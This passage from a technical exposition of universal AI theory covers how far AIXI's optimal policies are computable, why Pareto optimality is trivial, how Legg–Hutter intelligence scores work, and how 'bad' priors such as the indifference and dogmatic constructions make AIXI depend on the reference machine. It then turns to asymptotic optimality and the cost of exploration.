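We can remove this dependence by moving the AIMU argument above up one level. Let program n now use a halting oracle, and run it on input n. The statement "program n outputs 0" is Σ⁰₂, so its negation is Π⁰₂. This means the negation is true exactly when every check in an infinite list succeeds, where a program can confirm each success. Assign weights 1/2, 1/4 and so on to the checks for "does not output 0", and let β give reward 1 forever with probability equal to the total weight of the checks that succeed. Let α do the same for "does not output 1".

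If program n outputs 0, α is worth 1 and β is worth less, so every optimal policy takes α. If program n outputs 1, every optimal policy takes β. No limit computable policy can get all of these choices right, because an oracle program d can compute the policy's action after the signal d and output 1 for α and 0 for β, making that action wrong. So no optimal policy for this environment is limit computable, however ties are broken.

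### A mixture that decides the halting problem

An agent that only has to be approximately optimal doesn't need to resolve ties between actions, but its policy can still be incomputable. Leike and Hutter construct a universal mixture for which every policy within 1/9 of the optimum could be used to decide the halting problem.

They define an environment ν that copies an ordinary universal mixture ξ until a signal n arrives. After that, action α gives reward 1/2 forever. Action β gives reward 1 forever if program n halts, and otherwise the environment stops responding. They then form a new mixture from ν with weight 1/2 and ξ with weight 1/8, which is universal by the lemma on mixing mixtures.

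Because ν and ξ give the same probability to every history up to the signal, nothing that happens before it can change their relative weights. The agent always reaches the choice with posterior weight 4/5 on ν and 1/5 on ξ. The values of the actions then lie within these bounds:

| | Value of α | Value of β |
|---|---|---|
| Program n halts | at most 0.6 | at least 0.8 |
| Program n runs forever | at least 0.4 | at most 0.2 |

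In both cases the better action is better by at least 0.2, whatever ξ contributes. Leike and Hutter use a cruder bound of 1/8, which is why their tolerance is 1/9. Anyone who knew the policy could determine whether program n halts by looking up the policy's action after the signal n. The mixture is itself a lower semicomputable environment, so this also proves the Σ⁰₁-hardness result for ε-optimal AINU.

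Since some ε-optimal policy is limit computable, an oracle for the halting problem would be enough to compute it. So for this mixture, finding an ε-optimal policy and solving the halting problem are equally hard, in that a solution to either yields a solution to the other.

The construction depends on ν having a large weight. Under another reference machine, ν might have a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and the rest of the mixture would then determine the agent's choice. The theorem does not rule out a machine for which some ε-optimal policy is computable at a fixed ε.

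### The iterative value

The iterative value makes both AINU and AIXI harder to approximate, because the iterative sum up to step m can fall as m grows, whereas the recursive sum cannot. A program has to approximate the sum for each m from below and then find the limit of these sums. This raises the optimal value by one level and places ε-optimal policies in Δ⁰₃ and exactly optimal ones in Δ⁰₄. The extra level disappears when the lifetime is finite, because m is then fixed, and for AIMU, because its environment never stops.

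The Σ⁰₃-hard case is based on whether program n halts on every input from some point on. After the signal n, action α gives reward 0 forever. If the agent takes β, the environment picks a hidden starting point i and runs program n on i, then i+1, and so on, giving reward 1 each time the program halts. If the program runs forever on one of these inputs, the environment stops and the iterative value counts none of the earlier rewards. Action β therefore has positive iterative value exactly when program n halts on every input from some point on, and an agent that prefers α in ties takes β in exactly those cases. As in the Π⁰₂-hard environment, the result depends on the rule for ties, since always taking β is also optimal.

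The corresponding result for AIXI doesn't rely on ties. Leike and Hutter change the mixture used for the halting problem so that β gives reward 1 only as long as a series of checks succeeds. In the special environment, the iterative value of β is then 1 if program n halts on every input and 0 otherwise, while the value of α is 1/2. Every policy within 1/9 of the optimum therefore decides this Π⁰₂ question, so for this mixture even ε-optimal iterative AIXI is not limit computable.

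### What is proved about AIXI

The abstract of Leike and Hutter's journal paper states that AIXI is not limit computable and so cannot be approximated using finite computation. Their 2015 abstract makes the same claim, and there the Π⁰₂-hard result for the iterative value supports it, at least for some reference machines. The journal paper adopts the recursive value instead. For that value, it proves three things about exactly optimal AIXI:

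- For every reference machine, some AIXI policy is Δ⁰₃.
- For every reference machine, no AIXI policy is computable.
- For some reference machine, AIXI is Σ⁰₁-hard.

These results do not establish the claim in the abstract, because the halting problem is also Σ⁰₁-hard and yet is limit computable. The Π⁰₂-hardness of AINU does not establish it either, because it holds for one particular ν and depends on exact ties. If ν is only one part of a mixture, the other environments will usually make the value of one of the two actions slightly higher, which breaks the tie.

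If a universal mixture produced ties between the values of actions after only finitely many histories, some AIXI policy would be limit computable. A program could store an action for each of these histories and, after any other history, choose the action with the highest current value estimate. Leike and Hutter list as open questions whether some universal mixture makes iterative AIXI tie infinitely often, and whether some universal mixture makes it tie only finitely often.

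An argument that goes beyond their papers, but uses only their tools, supports the abstract's claim for specially built mixtures. It applies the cancelling trick from the measure mixture to actions instead of digits. The argument averages any universal mixture, with equal weights, with a copy in which α and β swap effects at the one step after a signal. The average is also a universal mixture, and in it α and β lead to the same probabilities after every signal, so they always tie there.

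A new mixture gives weight 1/2 to the averaged mixture and 1/2 to the environment for which no optimal AINU policy is limit computable. In that environment, rewards after the choice do not depend on the agent's later actions. The averaged mixture adds the same value to both actions, so the better action in that environment is also better in the new mixture. AIXI must therefore choose correctly after every signal that matters, which no limit computable policy can do. So the recursive value does not make every exactly optimal AIXI limit computable.

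For an arbitrary reference machine, the published bounds leave a wide gap, from "not computable" up to Δ⁰₃. The constructions give large weights to environments designed to be difficult, so they show little about machines not designed for this purpose.

Later work has improved some related results but has not closed this gap. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the optimal value, before any division by probabilities or weights, is lower semicomputable if the possible rewards are non-negative and include 0. A program can go through all deterministic policies, approximate the value of each from below and record the highest value so far. Lower semicomputability can fail when rewards are negative. Wyeth and Hutter note that their result does not directly improve the one for ε-optimal AIXI, which needs only limit computability.

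*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) changes the class of environments instead. It uses a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle, and which may answer at random when the probability in question lies exactly on the threshold. An agent can therefore ask which of two actions is better and get a usable answer even if they are tied, without detecting the tie. The paper obtains a limit computable class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and strategies that are exactly optimal for beliefs over the class. Since these agents have a different prior from AIXI, the result does not show where AIXI falls in the hierarchy.

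*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as incomputable but approximable "from below" by algorithms that improve with more computation. Wyeth and Hutter's theorem makes this precise for the value, where the best lower bound found so far never gets worse. The corresponding action may still change many times, and a program may switch from the right action to a worse one before it settles.

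## Pareto optimality, intelligence scores and the choice of reference machine

AIXI is optimal in ξ, but the lever examples show that it can do much worse than AIMU in the environment μ where it actually acts. Hutter nevertheless wrote in 2005 that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal. To assess that claim, we need a standard of optimality that an agent can meet without knowing μ.

### Pareto optimality

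A policy π is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well as π in every environment of the class and better in at least one. Performance is measured by the policy's value before the first action.

We use the two hypotheses about the risky lever again, with γ = 0.9, and the first pull of that lever is final. We also add a third lever, which is broken and gives reward 0 forever once the agent pulls it.

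| Policy | Value if the risky lever pays | Value if it never pays |
|---|---|---|
| Always pull the safe lever | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pull the risky lever | 0.9 | 0 |
| Pull the broken lever | 0 | 0 |

If the class contains only these two environments, the first two policies are Pareto optimal, because each achieves a higher value in one of the environments than any other policy does. Pulling the broken lever is not Pareto optimal, because the safe lever is better in both environments.

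Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal in the class of all lower semicomputable environments. Suppose that some policy π′ did at least as well as AIXI in every environment, and better by an amount d in an environment ρ. By linearity, a policy's value in ξ is the weighted average of its values in the separate environments. The advantage in ρ would raise this average by w(ρ) · d, where w(ρ) is the positive weight of ρ, and no other environment would lower it. So π′ would have a higher value in ξ than AIXI, which is impossible because AIXI maximizes that value.

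The proof of Pareto optimality works for any positive weights, including weights that favour long programs over short ones. Pareto optimality therefore gives no reason to prefer a prior based on Ockham's razor to some other prior.

### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Leike and Hutter prove that in this class every policy is Pareto optimal, including one that always pulls the broken lever.

Let π be any policy, and suppose that a rival π′ does better than π in some environment. The two policies must then act differently after some history that both can produce. Let h be such a history, with k−1 steps, after which they differ for the first time and some discount weight remains. Leike and Hutter construct the following environment μ:

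- For the first k−1 steps, μ returns the percepts in h, whatever the agent does.
- If the agent then takes the action that π takes after h, μ gives reward 1 forever.
- If the agent takes any other action, μ gives reward 0 forever.

In μ, both policies produce the history h and earn the same rewards up to step k−1. From step k onwards, π earns 1 at every step and π′ earns nothing, so the value of π is higher by Γ(k)/Γ(1). If γ = 0.9 and the policies first differ at step 5, the gap is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. So π′ does worse than π in at least one environment, and the same argument applies to every other rival.

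The environment μ belongs to the class even if π is incomputable, because a program for μ only has to store the finitely many percepts in h and a single action. A different rival may require a different μ, and Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments" because together they ensure that no rival Pareto dominates π. The proof extends to policies that choose at random by letting μ reward an action that π is more likely than π′ to take after h.

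The class of two environments in the lever example had no buddy environment for the broken lever, but the full class contains one in which the broken lever gives reward 1 forever and the other two levers give nothing. Leike and Hutter note that μ needs only finitely many internal states, so Pareto optimality is also trivial in much smaller classes than AIXI's, as long as they contain all environments of this kind.

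Pareto optimality is easy to achieve because it ignores how much each environment matters. A policy that does badly in almost every environment is still Pareto optimal if each other policy does worse than it in at least one environment, however odd.

### Balanced Pareto optimality and Legg–Hutter intelligence

Balanced Pareto optimality takes the weights into account. A policy π has this property if, for every other policy π′,

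Σ w(ν) · ([V^π in ν] − [V^π′ in ν]) ≥ 0

where the sum runs over all environments ν. A gain in one environment can now make up for a loss in another, in proportion to their weights.

In 2007 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Hutter used a weighted sum of the same kind to define intelligence. They understood intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The Legg–Hutter intelligence of a policy is

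Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) · [V^π in ν]

If the weights add up to 1, this is the value of π in ξ at the start. If they add up to less than 1, the two numbers differ by a constant factor, which doesn't affect the ranking of policies. Legg and Hutter's original definition covered only computable measures and had no explicit discounting. Leike and Hutter apply it to all lower semicomputable environments, with discounting.

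A policy is balanced Pareto optimal if and only if no policy has a higher intelligence score Υ. AIXI has the highest value in ξ by definition, so it has the highest Υ, provided that the agent and the score use the same ξ. The proof doesn't depend on what the environments are like or how AIXI behaves in them. If we replaced ξ with any other mixture in both the agent and the score, the agent for that mixture would have the highest score instead.

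*From AGI to ASI* takes this as the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal. It accepts that AIXI does not achieve the highest reward in every environment, and claims only that no agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior. It adds that this prior is not an arbitrary choice, because algorithmic information theory motivates it from first principles. That theory motivates giving less weight to longer programs, but it does not single out a reference machine, and the choice of machine determines which programs are short.

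In the earlier example with two lever hypotheses, swapping the program lengths raises the risky lever's score from 0.3 to 0.6, while the safe lever's stays at 0.5. Under each prior, the agent that plans with that prior scores highest.

No policy can score exactly 0 or 1, because the class contains an environment that gives reward 1 forever, whatever the agent does, and another that gives reward 0 forever. If each has a weight of 0.001, all scores lie between 0.001 and 0.999. An agent that minimizes expected reward in ξ gets the lowest possible score. Achieving this is about as hard as achieving the highest score, because inverting the rewards turns one task into the other.

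Although AIXI is incomputable, computable policies can come as close to its score as we like. With γ = 0.9, the first 44 steps carry more than 99 per cent of the discount weight, so a policy that copies AIXI for 44 steps and then repeats one action forever scores less than 0.01 below AIXI. This policy is computable because, as with a finite lifetime, its actions fit in a finite table, even if nobody knows the table's entries. The same argument shows that for any other policy, including the worst, there are computable policies with scores as close to it as we like.

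### Changing the prior behind the score

Leike and Hutter show that if we keep AIXI's original ξ but measure its score with another universal mixture, AIXI can score almost 0 while other policies score almost 1.

Let a be AIXI's first action. Define an environment ν that gives reward 0 forever if the agent starts with a, and reward 1 forever if it starts with anything else. This environment is computable, since its program only has to contain the action a. By the lemma on mixing mixtures,

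ξ′ = 0.99 · ν + 0.01 · ξ

is also a universal mixture. Measured with ξ′, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and every policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. The rest of the policy hardly matters, so an agent that picks any other first action and then acts as badly as possible would be rated far more intelligent than AIXI.

Legg and Joel Veness suggested in 2013 choosing a symmetric universal prior, under which an agent that acts at random scores 1/2. That score is sensible, but requiring it would not rule out the mixture ξ′. If there are two actions and the random policy scores 1/2 under ξ, it also scores 1/2 under ξ′, because its value in ν is 1/2. The stricter requirement that every environment have the same weight as its copy with inverted rewards would exclude ξ′, because no single ν of this kind could then have a weight of 0.99.

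### The indifference prior

A change of prior can also affect the agent itself. Leike and Hutter construct an "indifference prior", which gives a universal mixture in which every policy is optimal for an agent with a finite lifetime m.

Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and let U be an ordinary universal machine. The new machine U′ first reads m random bits, s₁ to sₘ, and then runs U on the rest of its input. At step t, U′ passes the agent's action to U if sₜ is 0 and the opposite action if sₜ is 1.

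Since sₜ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, U receives each action with probability 1/2, whatever the agent chose. If one of U's levers gives a reward of 0.2 and the other 0.8, the agent expects 0.5 from either. The agent can't learn to do better, because each step uses a new bit. In the resulting mixture ξ′, the first m percepts don't depend on the agent's actions, and later rewards have no weight. All policies therefore have the same value, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. U′ is still universal, because it acts exactly like U when all m bits are 0. If there are more than two actions, we can number them and let U′ add a random number to the agent's choice, wrapping around after the last action.

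Leike and Hutter regard U′ as an unnatural machine. For a lifetime of 1,000 steps, it needs 1,000 bits before it can run anything, so all its programs are at least that long. It also works only for the lifetime m it was built for. If the agent lives longer, its later actions reach U unchanged and the ties may disappear.

Prediction has a similar weakness over a finite period. If the shortest program for a sequence has 1,000 bits, the limit on wrong guesses guarantees nothing about the first 1,000 guesses.

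### The dogmatic prior

The second construction also works for an agent with an infinite future. For any computable policy π, Leike and Hutter find a universal mixture that makes AIXI follow π as long as π's expected reward stays above a chosen threshold ε.

They start with an ordinary universal mixture ξ and define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π. At the agent's first departure from π, ν switches to reward 0 forever, which they call hell. This environment is lower semicomputable, because a program can approximate ξ from below and check each action against π. Leike and Hutter then form the mixture

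ξ′ = 1/2 · ν + ε/2 · ξ

which is universal by the lemma on mixing mixtures. They call the corresponding prior dogmatic, since the fear of hell makes the agent conform to π as if it were an ideology.

Take ε = 0.01, so that ν has weight 0.5 and ξ has weight 0.005. As long as the agent follows π, ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything it observes. Bayes' rule therefore never changes the ratio of their weights, and after any such history the posterior weight of ν is

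0.5 / (0.5 + 0.005) = 1/1.01 ≈ 0.990

The remaining 0.0099 or so belongs to ξ, which includes every possible environment, among them the true one.

Now suppose that π has value 0.02 in ξ after the current history. For example, π might always pull a lever that gives a reward of 0.02.

| Choice | Value in ν | Value in ξ | Value in ξ′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with π | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Depart from π | 0 | at most 1 | at most 0.0099 |

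The agent continues with π. It would do so even if under ξ alone it were practically certain that the next lever gives reward 1 forever, because departing from π is worth at most ξ's share of the posterior weight. The same agent would switch levers if it used the ordinary mixture ξ.

The agent also won't find out that ν is wrong, because it never departs from π. A single reward above 0 after a departure would reduce the weight of ν to zero, and from then on the agent would act like an AIXI agent with the original ξ. By on-policy convergence, the agent's estimate of the value of π approaches the true value, so it correctly expects 0.02 and keeps following π.

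The prior no longer guarantees that the agent follows π when the value of π in ξ is very low. Below 0.01 the theorem does not apply, and below 0.0099 some departure from π may be worth more. A smaller ε lowers this limit, so with ε = 0.0001 the agent would still follow a policy worth only 0.0002.

Leike and Hutter apply the result to sequence prediction, a task one might expect AIXI to master. The agent guesses one binary digit at each step and receives a reward of 1 for each correct guess. Let π be a policy that guesses every third digit correctly and the others wrongly. An AIXI agent that is dogmatic about π follows it and gets a third of the digits right, whereas random guessing would get half right. With γ = 0.9, the true value of π never falls below about 0.3, even just after a correct guess, so the agent always has reward to lose by deviating from π.

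The result is different for an agent that cares only about its next reward. Such an agent eventually learns to expect a reward of almost 0 from following π whenever π is about to guess wrong. It then has nothing to lose by trying the other digit, and the reward it receives shows that the threat of hell was false. Leike and Hutter say that AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction with this very short horizon.

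A dogmatic prior can keep an agent in any situation, such as a loop of states or one lever among many, as long as the expected reward stays above ε. Leike and Hutter point out that this affects other Bayesian agents too, if we can choose their prior weights freely and some mistakes are hard to reverse.

### AIXI agents that copy other policies

With the dogmatic prior, we can make AIXI score almost as well, or as badly, as any computable policy in every environment. Leike and Hutter do this by choosing ε small enough for the early part of the agent's life.

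Suppose γ = 0.9 and we allow a difference of 0.01 in value. Two policies that agree for the first 44 steps differ in value by less than 0.01, so AIXI only has to follow π for 44 steps. There are finitely many histories of that length or shorter. After each of them, π has a positive value in ξ, because some environment in the mixture produces exactly that history and then gives reward 1 forever. If ε is below the smallest of these values, the dogmatic prior for π and ε makes AIXI follow π for all 44 steps. Its value is then within 0.01 of π's in every environment, including incomputable ones.

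The first of three consequences is that AIXI with a bad prior can score close to the minimum when we measure its score with an ordinary ξ. By the argument about stored tables, some computable policy scores within 0.005 of the minimum under ξ. We can choose a prior that makes AIXI dogmatic about this policy, so that it copies the policy closely enough for their scores to differ by at most 0.005. AIXI then scores within 0.01 of the minimum under ξ, but it is still an AIXI agent and has the highest possible score under its own prior.

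We can also measure π with the dogmatic mixture ξ′. AIXI for ξ′ has the top score under ξ′, and π is within 0.01 of it, so π is almost optimal. The same holds for every computable policy, given a suitable universal mixture. Leike and Hutter give the example of a policy that does nothing, which is then nearly the most intelligent policy.

The result is exact for an agent with a finite lifetime, because every deterministic policy's actions over that lifetime fit in a finite table and are therefore computable. For each such policy, some universal mixture makes the policy's action the only optimal one after every history it can produce in that time. This differs from the indifference prior, which makes all policies optimal for a single mixture, because each policy here has its own mixture and no ties remain along its histories.

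### Why prediction is less sensitive

Solomonoff's prior also depends on the reference machine, but changing the machine raises the limit on mistakes by at most a constant. If programs for one machine need at most 100 extra bits to run on another, a predictor may make up to 100 additional mistakes in total because of the change.

*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) points out that the theorems still allow very poor early predictions and decisions, because the error bounds are finite but can be arbitrarily large for a particular sequence. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) studies a learned predictor that only approximates the ideal one. Suppose we train it on the mixture for one machine, with a remaining error of η, and test it on environments drawn from the prior for another. The penalty for changing machines is then of the order of c + 4^c · η, where c is the largest difference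 in program length between the two machines. This penalty doesn't depend on the environment or the number of steps. But with c = 10, 4^c is about a million, so the approximation has to be very accurate for the second term to be small.

An agent can lose far more than a predictor because a wrong belief about an action it doesn't take produces no wrong prediction. The dogmatic agent predicts its percepts exactly as well as an agent with the original ξ that follows the same policy. A predictor's total error is limited, but the dogmatic agent can give up reward at every step without making any mistake about what it observes. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI can have no invariance theorem like the one for prediction. They attribute this to discounting, which forces the agent to begin collecting reward early, when it still relies heavily on its prior. The prior's bias then persists because the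 agent doesn't explore enough.

We can still derive a weak guarantee from dominance. *Realism about the external world* (2026) states that the universal priors of any two machines differ by at most constant factors, and the same holds for AIXI's mixtures. Suppose that machine V can run every program for U with c extra bits, and U can run every program for V with d extra bits. Then ξ for V is at least 2^(−c) times ξ for U, and ξ for U is at least 2^(−d) times ξ for V. Since rewards are never negative, values at the start obey the same inequalities. Write Υ_U and Υ_V for the scores measured with the two machines, and AIXI_U and AIXI_V for the agents. Then

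Υ_U(AIXI_V) ≥ 2^(−d) · Υ_V(AIXI_V) ≥ 2^(−d) · Υ_V(AIXI_U) ≥ 2^(−c−d) · Υ_U(AIXI_U)

The middle step holds because AIXI_V has the highest score under its own machine. If c and d are both 3 bits, AIXI_V achieves at least 1/64 of the top score under U. If c is 7 and d is 100, the guaranteed share is about 6 × 10⁻³³, which is too small to be useful in practice. Changing the machine adds only a limited number of errors for a predictor, but it may remove nearly all of AIXI's score.

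### Short translations between machines

One response to the bad priors is to accept only reference machines that can easily simulate one another. Hutter suggested in his 2005 book that a short program on some agreed machine should be enough to simulate the machine behind the prior. Leike and Hutter consider this requirement and its reverse, that a short program on the prior's machine should be enough to simulate the agreed one.

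"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" calculates the lengths of the translations between machines for its own constructions. The machine for the indifference prior needs m extra bits to run ordinary programs, so a strict limit would exclude it for all but very short lifetimes. The machine for the dogmatic prior needs only −log₂ ε extra bits, rounded up, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01. To run the dogmatic machine's programs, the ordinary machine needs a description of π, ε and itself, plus a fixed number of bits. This is short if π is simple, as "always take action 0" is.

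A limit on translation length would therefore have to be very strict to exclude dogmatic priors. If we allowed only 3 bits for running ordinary programs, ε would have to be at least 1/8, and this construction could no longer make the agent follow a policy with a value below 1/8. A limit of 1 bit would raise the minimum ε to 1/2.

The worst cases are easier to exclude. To make AIXI copy a policy whose value under ξ is one in a million, ε must be below one in a million, so the machine needs at least 20 extra bits for ordinary programs. With this construction, the 7-bit machine can make AIXI follow a policy with value 0.02, but not one whose value under ξ is almost zero. Short translations in both directions also strengthen the guarantee from dominance.

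Even so, a difference of one bit can change what AIXI does. In the earlier example of a lever that the agent can test, AIXI tested it when the program for "pays" had 4 bits and never did when that program had 5. In the example with a final pull, swapping the program lengths changes each relative weight by a factor of two, and the agent's score under the original prior falls from 0.5 to 0.3. That is better than the guaranteed quarter of the top score, but the guarantee applies only to an average over environments. If the risky lever never pays, the agent's actual value is 0 and AIMU's is 0.5.

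As Leike and Hutter observe, the requirement also leaves the original question open. A translation is short or long only relative to some agreed machine, and we still have to choose that machine.

### The search for a natural machine

The dependence on the reference machine would matter less if some machine were natural in a sense that everyone had to accept. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller, published in 2010, to find natural machines without choosing one first. A universal machine that receives random bits may begin to imitate another machine, and this is more probable when the translation is short. If this process were repeated forever and the long-run shares of the machines settled into a stable distribution, machines that others imitate easily would have large shares and could be called natural. Müller proved that no stable distribution exists over all universal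 machines, and he took the reason for this failure as a sign that other attempts to remove the dependence would fail as well.

Averaging over all machines doesn't remove the choice either, because one still has to choose the machines' weights. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* studies predictors that mix the universal priors of many machines. If the mixture includes all universal machines, the resulting class of priors is the one Solomonoff's method already produces. The paper partly answers Hutter's question about natural machines. If some group of machines is especially suitable for induction, it can't be a group that allows arbitrary weights on machines or mixtures.

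*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) makes a more modest proposal: agree on a machine by convention, as a "Schelling point" that people can settle on because they expect others to do the same. Researchers could still write programs in their preferred languages and add an interpreter for the agreed machine. The paper argues that if the machine's designers also keep certain basic programs short, the exact choice of machine matters little.

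That argument concerns prediction. For AIXI, agreeing on a reference machine would make scores comparable, since everyone would use the same ξ, and would make it harder to design a prior around a favourite policy after seeing the task. But the agreed machine can still happen to have a shorter program for "this lever never gives reward" than for "this lever gives reward". AIXI may then never try a good lever, because agreeing on a prior doesn't make it explore.

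*Realism about the external world* takes the opposite approach and counts only statements that hold for every universal machine as predictions of its theory. This fits the usual practice in algorithmic information theory, where theorems hold regardless of the machine. Some results about AIXI still hold under this rule, including its incomputability, on-policy convergence and Pareto optimality, though every policy is Pareto optimal. But the rule leaves almost no predictions about which actions AIXI takes. With a finite lifetime, every deterministic policy is AIXI's behaviour for some universal mixture, so the theory would not predict any particular action.

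### Optimality relative to a prior

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of machine, but allow that it may still serve as a gold standard for AI. In the abstract of *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Hutter, Quarel and Catt call AIXI "the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior" without that qualification, and describe it as an agent that learns to act optimally in unknown environments. If "optimally" means with the highest value in the true environment, this is false in general, since a dogmatic AIXI agent can remain at a lever worth 0.02 next to one worth 1. If it means with the highest value in ξ, AIXI acts optimally by definition, whether or not it learns anything.

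*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* still lists Pareto optimality among AIXI's good properties, but acknowledges that a badly chosen universal prior can stop AIXI from converging to optimal behaviour. It recommends adding exploration rather than searching for a better reference machine.

Optimality relative to a prior is still meaningful, because someone who has chosen a prior and accepts its weights has no reason to prefer a policy with a lower value in ξ. *From AGI to ASI* can therefore use the Legg–Hutter score consistently, as long as it states the reference machine for each score. Without a stated machine, a claim that one agent is more intelligent than another may be true for one universal mixture and false for another.

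Bayesian results also depend on a prior, and statisticians often defend them by pointing out that enough data will outweigh it. This defence doesn't work for AIXI, because its prior influences which data it collects. Of the standards Leike and Hutter compare, only weak asymptotic optimality is achievable, nontrivial and independent of the reference machine. It requires the average shortfall from the best possible value to approach zero over time, and AIXI does not meet it.

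## Convergence to optimal behaviour and the cost of exploration

A standard of optimality that doesn't depend on a prior has to compare an agent with AIMU in the true environment and give the agent time to learn. The first results under such a standard were encouraging. They concern Bayesian agents, which, like AIXI, maximize expected reward in a weighted mixture of environments, but the mixture may cover any class of environments.

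### Self-optimising policies

In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter (2002) calls a policy self-optimising in a class of environments if, as its lifetime grows, its average reward per step approaches the highest possible average in every environment in the class. The policy may differ from one lifetime to another. He proves that if a class has any self-optimising policy, the Bayesian agent for that class is also self-optimising.

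Suppose some policy comes within 0.001 of the best average reward in every environment. Its shortfall, averaged over the class with the prior weights, is at most 0.001. The Bayesian agent has the highest value in the mixture, so its weighted average shortfall is also at most 0.001. Shortfalls are never negative, so the agent's shortfall in an environment μ with weight 1/8 is at most 0.008. As the lifetime grows, the 0.001 bound shrinks towards zero, and the 0.008 bound shrinks with it because the weight of μ stays the same.

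Hutter also proved a version for discounted rewards, in which posterior weights replace the prior weights. With probability 1 the weight of the true environment doesn't shrink to zero, so the same division still works. The theorem now requires that at late steps some policy does almost as well as possible, from the current history onwards, in every environment of the class. Leike reports that this theorem has caused great confusion, because Hutter's 2005 book doesn't make clear which histories count. Only histories that the Bayesian agent itself produces do. If another policy explores thoroughly and then hands over control, the Bayesian agent will act well from there, but it may never explore that thoroughly on its own.

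### Ergodic Markov decision processes

Hutter applied the theorem to Markov decision processes, in which the probabilities of the next percept depend only on the latest percept (the state) and the next action. Such a process is ergodic, in his sense, if some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1. This excludes traps, since no policy could leave one to visit the other states again.

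A self-optimising policy for these environments can act at random for a while, estimate the transition probabilities by counting how often each action leads from one state to another, and then follow the best policy for those estimates. With a lifetime of a million steps, it might explore for 10,000 steps, or 1 per cent of the total, and the errors in its estimates would also be of the order of 1 per cent. In general, the loss in average reward shrinks in proportion to one over the cube root of the lifetime. The Bayesian agent doesn't follow this procedure, but the theorem guarantees that it also converges.

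With discounting, the random phase must take up a vanishing share of the remaining weight. Hutter therefore requires γ(t+1)/γ(t) to approach 1, which makes the effective horizon grow without limit. Weights of 1/t² meet this condition, but geometric weights don't.

In the example of the lever that an agent can test and then leave, the agent never tested it when γ was 0.9 and the relative weight on the lever paying was 1/9. Suppose instead that the reward at step t has weight 1/(t(t+1)), which makes the horizon grow with the agent's age. The two pulls needed for a test then take up a shrinking share of the total weight on future rewards. From step 17 onwards, testing at once is worth more than never testing, and the optimal plan is to test at step 33.

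The result holds for agents whose mixture contains only ergodic processes. It doesn't cover AIXI, even when AIXI acts in an ergodic process, because AIXI's mixture also contains environments with traps, and a dogmatic prior can give these high weight.

### Why the theorem fails for AIXI's class

Two environments show that AIXI's class has no self-optimising policy. In the first, taking α as the first action leads to reward 0 forever, and taking β leads to reward 1 forever. In the second, the effects are swapped. A policy that starts with α gets an average reward of 0 in the first environment, where 1 was possible, and a policy that starts with β gets 0 in the second. Choosing by a coin toss loses half of the reward on average in each. No later action can change the rewards, so a longer lifetime doesn't help.

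The discounted version evaluates a policy from the current history onwards, so past mistakes no longer count. After the first action in this pair, every policy is optimal. But the discounted version also fails if the dangerous choice remains available, as in the two-lever example when pulling the risky lever is irreversible. After any number of safe pulls, pulling the risky lever loses 0.5 if it never gives reward, and never pulling it loses 0.4 if it does, so no policy is close to optimal in both cases.

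### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two standards for a single policy π and a class of environments. Both use the shortfall V*(h) − V^π(h) in the true environment, measured along the history that π produces. The policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if this shortfall approaches zero in every environment of the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, the average shortfall over steps 1 to n approaches zero as n grows. In stochastic settings, the convergence must hold with probability 1.

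Leike gives an example that separates weak from strong asymptotic optimality. One lever always gives reward 1 and the other always gives 0, and the agent pulls the bad lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. With γ = 0.9, its shortfall is at least 0.1 at each of these steps, so it isn't strongly asymptotically optimal. But the bad pulls become so rare that the average shortfall over the first 1,000 steps is only about 0.007, and it continues to fall towards zero. Weak asymptotic optimality thus permits infinitely many serious mistakes if the fraction of steps they take up tends to zero.

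### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010. Leike's version of the proof starts with an environment μ in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. Action β gives reward 1/2. If the agent takes action α at step t, it enters a corridor without rewards and then returns to the same choice. The corridor is as long as the effective horizon for a tolerance of 1/t. With γ = 0.9, an agent that enters at step 1,000 gets nothing for 66 steps.

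Suppose AIXI entered the corridor infinitely often. Each time, its value in μ would be at most 1/t, so by on-policy convergence its value in ξ would fall towards zero at these steps. But always taking β is worth 1/2 in μ. As in the proof that no AIXI is computable, the posterior weight of μ never falls below its prior weight w(μ), so always taking β is worth at least w(μ)/2 in ξ. AIXI would eventually follow a policy worth less in ξ than always taking β, which is impossible because AIXI maximises value in ξ. So there is a step t₀ after which AIXI never enters the corridor.

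Let ν be an environment that matches μ until t₀, after which α always gives reward 1. AIXI receives the same percepts in ν as in μ, so it never takes α after t₀. It earns 1/2 at every step when it could earn 1, and its average shortfall approaches 1/2. The environment ν is computable because its program only has to contain the number t₀.

Orseau calls this the good enough effect. The proof assumes only that the prior gives μ a positive weight, so it applies to every reference machine. A dogmatic prior makes AIXI avoid exploration from the start, but under any universal prior there are environments in which it stops exploring too early. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) points out that a Bayesian agent can fail even in a finite class of deterministic environments that all have positive weight. The pair of levers is an example of such a class.

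### Limits for every policy

Lattimore and Hutter asked whether any other agent could do better. They considered the class of all deterministic computable environments and proved three limits.

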